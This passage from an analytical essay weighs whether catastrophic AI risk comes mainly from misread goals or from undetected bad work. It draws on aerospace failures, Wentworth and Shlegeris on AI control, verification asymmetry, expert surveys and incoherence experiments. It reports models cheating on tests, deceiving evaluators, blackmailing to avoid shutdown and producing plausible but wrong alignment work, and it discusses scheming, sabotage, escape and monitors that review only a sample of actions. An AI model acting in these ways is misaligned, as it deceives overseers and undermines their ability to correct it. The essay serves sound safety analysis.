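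Some of Leveson's own cases fit the claim less well. In 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong number in a software file. The independent testers had checked default values instead of the numbers the rocket would use, and staff who noticed odd readings before launch couldn't get the warning to the right people. Everyone agreed on what the number should do, so this looks like a failure of checking.

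The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter could be an example of either an undetected bad output or a misread goal. Its ground software produced figures in English units, while the software that used them expected metric ones. The official report blamed programmers for not following the interface specification, in which case the requirement was clear and nobody noticed the violation. But the journalist James Oberg wrote that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had never specified the units, in which case the requirement was missing.

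NASA engineer Prokop had the same difficulty in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, which covers a larger set of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. She judged that extra code could have prevented the problem in 40% of them, a category that includes missing requirements, but she hesitates to blame the requirements for all of these. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters had a software failure when they crossed the international date line. Either a requirement about the date line or a realistic test would have caught the problem, so the incident can support both sides of the argument.

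### Software that can ask questions or deceive

Unlike an alarm, an AI system can consider why its designers care about water pressure, and it can ask them. A good assistant could fix many flawed specifications through a short conversation, which might seem to make the old figures irrelevant.

But the figures also describe mistakes made by people. The engineers who misunderstood the requirements for Voyager and Galileo were intelligent, wanted the missions to succeed, and could have asked each other anything. Lutz found that dangerous mistakes about how components fit together came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. An AI agent that writes software is in much the same position. It could ask whether the lander's sensors ever give a false signal, but only if it suspects that they might, and only someone on the hardware team could answer.

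Asking questions doesn't always help, because some have no answer yet. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complicated projects keep discovering requirements after deployment. Prokop judged that in 16% of the 55 incidents, nobody could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. An agent that asked about everything would still have gone wrong in those cases.

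The possibility of deception weakens the analogy much more. None of these systems could hide a fault on purpose, so the studies have no category for it. If the systems behind HSE's 34 incidents had been capable of sabotage, and sabotage had caused, say, 20 more incidents, specification would still account for 15, but its share would fall from 44% to 28%. The real number of extra cases could be zero or very large, and we can't tell which from the records of alarms and spacecraft.

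The engineering evidence therefore indicates that, when no person or machine is trying to deceive anyone, misunderstandings about what a system should do are a leading source of serious harm. The ability to ask questions probably reduces that harm without removing it. Concluding that misread goals carry most of the catastrophic risk from AI also requires assuming that sabotage will be rare or that people will usually catch it.

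### When there is no settled wish to read

Engineers who lose a lander agree that it should have landed safely, but people who ask an AI how to run a society may not even agree on what would count as success. Better checking can't help them without a standard to check against.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this problem will never go away. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A content moderation system, for example, has to weigh free expression against users' safety, and every formula for doing so sacrifices something important. Designers can keep the goals separate instead of combining them into one score, but the system still has to resolve the conflict whenever it chooses an action.

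The problem can arise even when every individual has a clear view. Suppose a country has three equally large groups of voters. The first ranks liberty above equality and equality above growth. The second ranks equality above growth and growth above liberty. The third ranks growth above liberty and liberty above equality. Two thirds of voters then prefer liberty to equality, two thirds prefer equality to growth, and two thirds prefer growth to liberty. If the government tells an AI to prioritize whatever most people prefer, there is no right answer, because whichever value the AI chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others.

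Suppose the AI picks one anyway and reorganises taxes, schools and courts around it. Even an AI that read the public's wishes perfectly would find no collective preference to follow, and even a perfect checker would find no agreed standard that the plan violates. By the two-question test, any resulting harm depends on neither a misread goal nor an undetected bad output. Unformed intent is therefore an alternative to both explanations of catastrophic risk, although people who worry about misread goals often treat it as part of their case.

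It could still contribute to a catastrophe if the choice became permanent. Spizzirri adds that AI systems can change the standards by which people judge them. For example, a system that needs its users' consent before doing anything important may learn to win their trust, and they may then agree to things they would once have refused. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the system had served them well.

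Disagreement about values matters less for some catastrophes than for others. Barnett quotes Yudkowsky as saying that alignment in practice would mean an AI that doesn't kill everyone, which is a much lower bar than perfect values. Almost every moral outlook condemns mass death, so an AI that causes it isn't acting on a question people have left undecided. Unformed intent is more relevant to a lasting loss of control, in which people survive under arrangements they never really chose and can no longer change.

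### Keeping the choice open

People who don't know what they want can avoid decisions they can't reverse. The manager with the full shared drive doesn't have to decide whether ten-year-old contracts matter, as long as the agent archives them. A government could likewise try a policy in one region, give it an end date, and require a new vote before extending it. This would require much less agreement than a permanent plan, because people who disagree about liberty and equality may still want to be able to change their minds.

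Spizzirri rejects the related proposal to keep updating an AI's values as people's views change. He argues that each new version will have the same defects as the last, and calls the result "a moving trap". This is a good objection to anyone who expects updates to produce a final and complete account of human values. It is weaker against people who only want to be able to correct the next mistake, since they can accept an imperfect account if they remain in charge of revising it.

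Delay also has drawbacks. If a country postpones a decision about military AI, a rival may make it first. Some options also can't be kept open together, since a valley can become a reservoir or a town but not both. Somebody then has to judge which options are worth preserving, and that judgement again depends on what people value.

An option can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a law lets voters replace the AI that runs their water supply, but after twenty years no engineer knows how to operate the pumps without it. The voters can still legally replace the AI, but doing so could leave them without water. The easiest way to answer the factual question of whether they could manage without it may be to ask the AI itself.

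## The case that uncheckable work carries most of the risk

Some researchers expect most of the catastrophic risk to arise when a company asks an AI how to make a far more capable AI safe and can't check the answer. People who have to ask an AI whether they could manage without it have a similar problem.

### A wrong answer that looks right

John Wentworth described this danger in January 2025 in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. AI control is the study of safety measures that work even if an AI deliberately tries to get around them. Wentworth thinks it addresses only a small part of the risk, because most of the disasters he expects don't begin with an AI that is trying to cause one.

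He divides the future into two stages. In the first, a lab builds an AI roughly as capable as a person, which greatly speeds up research. In the second, somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Wentworth expects this to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless people have first solved some hard technical problems, and the hope is that the early AI will solve them. He considers this the median path to disaster:

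1. The lab's alignment team asks the early AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
3. The team can't test the answer without building the superintelligence, and finds nothing wrong with it.
4. The lab builds the superintelligence, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late to correct it.

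A team can come to trust a wrong answer from an AI in several ways. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments for ideas the team already favours. If the team asks the AI to attack its own proposal, it may give reassuring arguments with a fatal gap, because an argument that convinces these particular researchers is easier to find than a real solution. The team may also trust the answer because someone has correctly concluded that the AI isn't scheming, even though the answer can still be wrong.

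In other variants, people are at fault. A large organisation may simplify a good solution so much when implementing it that it no longer works. Or its leaders may want an alignment team only for appearances. A better check would then help only if they acted on the result.

Wentworth's conclusion requires that most of the danger comes from later systems, that people can't easily verify whether those systems are aligned, and that early systems produce convincing errors. He mostly takes the danger of superintelligence for granted in this post, so someone who expects superintelligence to be fairly easy to align has no reason to accept his conclusion. He thinks many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2–20% because they think an early AI has roughly that chance of scheming successfully. He finds that range sensible for early scheming but thinks most of the risk comes later.

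He adds that verification methods that work on current AI may not work on later systems. Suppose an AI's written reasoning grows from a short train of thought into something like the records of a whole society. People could read only a tiny part of it, and some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were harmless. The reasoning might also be a poor guide to the results, just as a charity can discuss poverty endlessly without reducing it.

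The premise about convincing errors has the most evidence. Redwood Research has described current systems that oversell their work, and the medical reviewers in earlier experiments missed most of the errors researchers had planted. But we can't tell from these observations how often a future AI would make a fatal mistake that a well-funded team would miss.

There may also be many generations of AI between the first useful one and a superintelligence, each helping to align the next. If each of five handovers has an independent 10% chance of a fatal error that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. But smaller steps between generations might make each error less likely.

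### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied in the comments. He thought Wentworth's post described the main limits of AI control reasonably well, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give the field less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. An early AI that schemes might escape or sabotage research on a massive scale, and it seemed to him robustly good to prevent this. He hadn't justified a figure in detail, because that would require difficult forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI would push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control.

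Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of AI control. This brings him closer to Wentworth, who objects that early AI won't produce the research people need.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

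Wentworth and Shlegeris both place the danger largely in undetected bad work, because a perfect check would expose both sabotage and honest error. They differ over the AI's motive, so different evidence would reassure them. Proof that an early AI was honest would remove most of the danger Shlegeris describes, but Wentworth would still want to know whether its answer was correct.

A schemer might not sabotage this kind of research. One commenter suggested that it would hold back more on safety research than on research that makes AI more capable. Another replied that a superintelligence might wipe out earlier AI systems as readily as people. A schemer might then want to solve the alignment problem too, although it would want the superintelligence to serve the schemer's goals.

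### Two stages in numbers

Another commenter tested Wentworth's argument with invented numbers. Suppose the first stage carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the second a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

Suppose a billion dollars spent on AI control halves the first risk to 5%, and a billion spent on aligning superintelligence cuts the second from 99% to 98%. The results are

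0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for AI control, and

0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for alignment.

Out of 1,000 such futures, 100 end in the first stage and 891 in the second, which leaves nine survivors. The money for AI control saves half a future on average, and the money for alignment saves nine. Alignment saves more because cutting the second-stage risk by one percentage point doubles the chance of surviving that stage, from 0.01 to 0.02, while halving the first-stage risk raises the chance of surviving that stage by only about 6%, from 0.9 to 0.95.

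The commenter concluded that alignment and control are both worth billions, so the example isn't a case against AI control. That is reasonable if even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances is worth that much. But if money is limited, the example supports Wentworth's priorities, because by its numbers spending on alignment does 18 times as much good as spending on control.

The result depends heavily on the 99%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival at either stage. Keeping that assumption and changing only the second risk gives:

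| Risk in the second stage | Chance of surviving both stages | After halving the first risk | After doubling the odds in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 87.7% |

If the second stage carries a 5% risk, AI control becomes the better investment. The general rule is to invest first in the more dangerous stage, but this gives little guidance to people who disagree about which stage that is.

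The example also treats the two stages as separate, but if AI control stops early systems from sabotaging alignment research, it should make the second stage safer too. With the original numbers, control would have to raise the chance of surviving that stage from 1% to about 1.9% to do as much good as the money spent on alignment. That would be plausible if sabotage, rather than honest error, were the main obstacle to good research.

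Uncheckable work may not be the cause, even if the 99% figure is right. A superintelligence could also kill people because it misread a request, and the example doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

If people can judge alignment research that they couldn't have produced, the lab in Wentworth's story has a good chance of noticing that its AI's answer is wrong. Leike (2023) argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluating work is easier than producing it. His examples are that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that customers can choose between phones they couldn't build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a team may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

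Leike accepted some exceptions, mainly in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he didn't think alignment research was one of them. If it were, he argued, researchers would find it as hard to judge a colleague's good idea as to come up with it themselves. The colleague couldn't convince them and would have to wait for everyone to have the same idea. This argument is a good reason to think that researchers can recognise some good ideas, but a weaker reason to think they will reject a bad idea that an AI has made attractive.

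Leike proposed using AI assistants in levels to evaluate work that people can't judge alone. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate themselves, then use it to help them evaluate harder tasks, and so on. The main difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. A model might detect that a task is beyond its evaluators and take advantage of this.

Leike also described a way to measure whether such help works. Researchers take a real answer, plant a flaw in a copy, and show each evaluator either the original or the copy. They then compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without an assistant. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model. Leike acknowledged that people who plant flaws may choose ones that aren't very hard to find.

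In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the optimistic intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists often think about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, which is conjectured but unproved, some of these problems are hard to solve. But the conjecture covers only problems that people selected because their solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

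An objector in the comments pointed out that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter gave the example of multiplying two prime numbers, such as 101 and 103, which is easier than establishing that 10,403 is the product of exactly two primes. Checking becomes easy if the seller also has to provide the factors. The optimistic view therefore requires only that people can insist on answers that are easy to check. Nobody knows whether the solution to aligning a superintelligence comes in that form. A machine-checked proof would help only with properties that someone had managed to write down.

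Wentworth replied that asking for clearer work is less effective against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clear but isn't. He also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The objector answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that people who delegate work to AI need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

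How reliably people need to catch bad work depends on how many chances they get. An employer who catches one fraud in five will probably expose a repeat offender before the firm goes bankrupt, but a lab that accepts one fatally wrong answer about superintelligence may not get another chance.

The objector's best evidence comes from contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone points them out, so an AI that finds flaws could be very useful even to people who couldn't find them alone. Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice flaws too subtle to recognise, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. The objector suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and noted that someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by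 breaking in. That kind of test is possible for software, but an equivalent test of a superintelligence's safety could itself be catastrophic.

A third commenter asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws. An AI reports a flaw, people fix it, and the AI reports another. When the reports end, either the work is sound or the AI has missed something. Leike's examples mostly concern the easier job of confirming a reported flaw, while Wentworth's lab needs to know that no fatal flaw remains.

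### Buying a fridge

Wentworth applies his pessimism to household products in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which compares his views with Paul Christiano's. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Because customers overlook these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to overlook faults in the same way, partly because "we don't even understand what we want".

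A commenter replied that looking closely at popular products more often reveals clever features than faults, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they couldn't do themselves. A fridge can have many faults and still be far better than anything its owner could make. Whether alignment research can also be flawed but good enough depends on how much error is tolerable when aligning a superintelligence. Wentworth himself thinks there is a significant chance that delegating most alignment work to AI would succeed, although he doesn't expect it to usually work.

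Some of his examples support a different conclusion from the one he draws. He says he couldn't check a proof that a particular fridge was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them were right. A bad fridge could be a verification failure if he has a settled preference that is hard to put into words. But if he has never decided whether he cares more about noise or space, his intent is unformed, and inspecting the fridge more carefully won't resolve that.

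### When checking is possible but too expensive

Shlegeris thinks people often misunderstand why AI will be hard to oversee. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action by an early, roughly human-level AI if they spent enough time on it, but that such an AI will take far too many actions for anyone to study each one.

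Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and its reviewers have 1,000 hours a day between them. If they divide their time equally among the actions, each gets 36 seconds. If an automated monitor picks out the 100 most suspicious actions, each can get ten hours, which might be enough to uncover a subtle backdoor. But this works only if the backdoor is among the 100. Reviews can also come too late, or keep agents waiting so long that the company is tempted to skip the reviews.

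On this view, much of the risk from early AI comes from work that people could check but can't afford to. More reviewers, cheaper reviews or fewer AI actions would all reduce it. Wentworth's scenario is harder to fix with money, because the team may have plenty of time to study the AI's answer and still not understand the problem well enough to see what is wrong.

### Leike's optimism in 2026

In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever. Early in 2025 he had been nervous because new models trained heavily by trial and error often cheated on tests and deceived people. Over the following months, Anthropic's scores improved considerably on automated audits, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

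He was most encouraged by how well simple remedies worked. For example, Anthropic trained its models on data designed to prevent "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and the measured rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The model became less aware of tests and behaved better, which is some evidence that it wasn't behaving well just because it recognised the tests.

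Leike thinks people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it well. Human experts in the field could read and understand its work. If humans can solve the problem, an AI with the same ability should be able to solve it too.

Leike admits that aligning models whose actions people can't understand is still unsolved. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He suggests working around the problem by giving models research goals with measurable results, letting them try many ideas, and replicating the most interesting findings. He also expects people to keep reviewing important results for a while, which would help catch errors shared by many copies of a model.

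His evidence is more relevant to Shlegeris's worry than to Wentworth's. Better audit scores suggest that models are less inclined to deceive or sabotage, but they are much weaker evidence that an honest model's theory of superintelligence is correct. A model with human-level research ability will also make human-level mistakes, and the later TASTE results suggest that models still lack some of the judgement this work requires.

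Leike's plan also depends on people being able to follow what the AI researcher is doing. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### How experts divide the risk

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the closest attempt to ask experts how much of the catastrophic risk comes from misread goals and how much from undetected bad work. In August 2020, the survey asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Of these, 75 responded.

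| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly takes over | 10–12.5% |
| Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals | 10–12.5% |
| War made worse by AI | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10–12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

The researchers disagreed widely, although these medians suggest an even division. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Confidence in their own answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The medians don't sum to 100%, because the median for each row can come from a different person. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the first three scenarios, the median total was 50%.

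That half of the risk is the part relevant to this debate, but the survey doesn't divide it by type of failure. The hostile AI in the first scenario might have misunderstood a request, or a lab might have built it after accepting a flawed safety method. War and misuse would often involve neither failure. The researchers also answered the survey more than six years ago, before anyone had used AI agents for serious research.

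In a newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts and found that they broadly fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. This helps to explain why people disagree about the size of the risk, but Field didn't ask the experts to divide the risk by cause. Only about 10% of those invited took part, so they may not be typical.

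In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 areas of risk. In 18 of them, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. The areas include weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment, and the concentration of power. The study can help governments decide which harms to prepare for, but it puts an attack on a power grid in the same area whether a criminal ordered it or an agent left a backdoor by mistake. It also counts financial losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far less severe than the extinction Wentworth has in mind.

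The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much estimates of AI's share of disasters depend on the rule for counting a disaster as AI-related. Some forecasters could hardly imagine a disaster that didn't involve AI. Others gave AI a smaller share because they saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters and still report different shares for AI.

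Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models instead of people. When asked for the most likely primary cause of a catastrophe, the models answered "rogue AI" 88% of the time. That category included both AI that pursues flawed objectives and AI that deceives people, so the figure may overstate how much the models agreed. The other choices were competition between developers, failures within organisations and malicious use. Wentworth's scenario could fit under "rogue AI", because a superintelligence does the killing, or under organisational failure, because the lab made the mistake.

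Kauk warns that the models probably repeat what people have written. The models' estimates of the overall risk were also much closer together than those of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of whom gave answers between 0% and 70%. The models' agreement therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 independent judgments in favor of any account of the danger.

### Failures that follow no plan

Experiments can show how current models fail, even if they can't show how future ones will cause a catastrophe. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that make mistakes consistently do the wrong thing or behave unpredictably. They used a standard formula from statistics:

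error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees. If it always holds the room at 22, its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 2² + 0 = 4. If it holds the room at 18 half the time and 22 the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 4, so its mean squared error is again 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

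Hägele and colleagues gave models tasks including science questions, coding problems and questions about safety, and repeated each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, even across attempts at the same question. Larger models in one family were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about the same or less coherent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

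This modestly supports Wentworth's view that scheming isn't the main danger, since a successful schemer has to stick to a plan. But the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are now far behind the best systems, and none of the tasks resembled months of research.

Bias and variance also don't correspond to misread goals and undetected bad work. A model that always gets the same fact wrong has a bias, even if it understood the question. Random errors are often easier to catch. If an agent's answer is wrong in one run out of ten, independently each time, at least two of three runs will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Comparing three runs would expose most of these errors, but it wouldn't expose a mistaken assumption that the agent makes every time. Rerunning a task also doesn't help once an agent has deleted a database.

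The study doesn't test much of what the two sides disagree about. Every task used to measure bias had a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks weren't badly misspecified, so their results can't show that badly stated goals are a minor problem. They worry that when developers do train a model on the wrong objective, that mistake could become the main source of error as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the objective more consistently.
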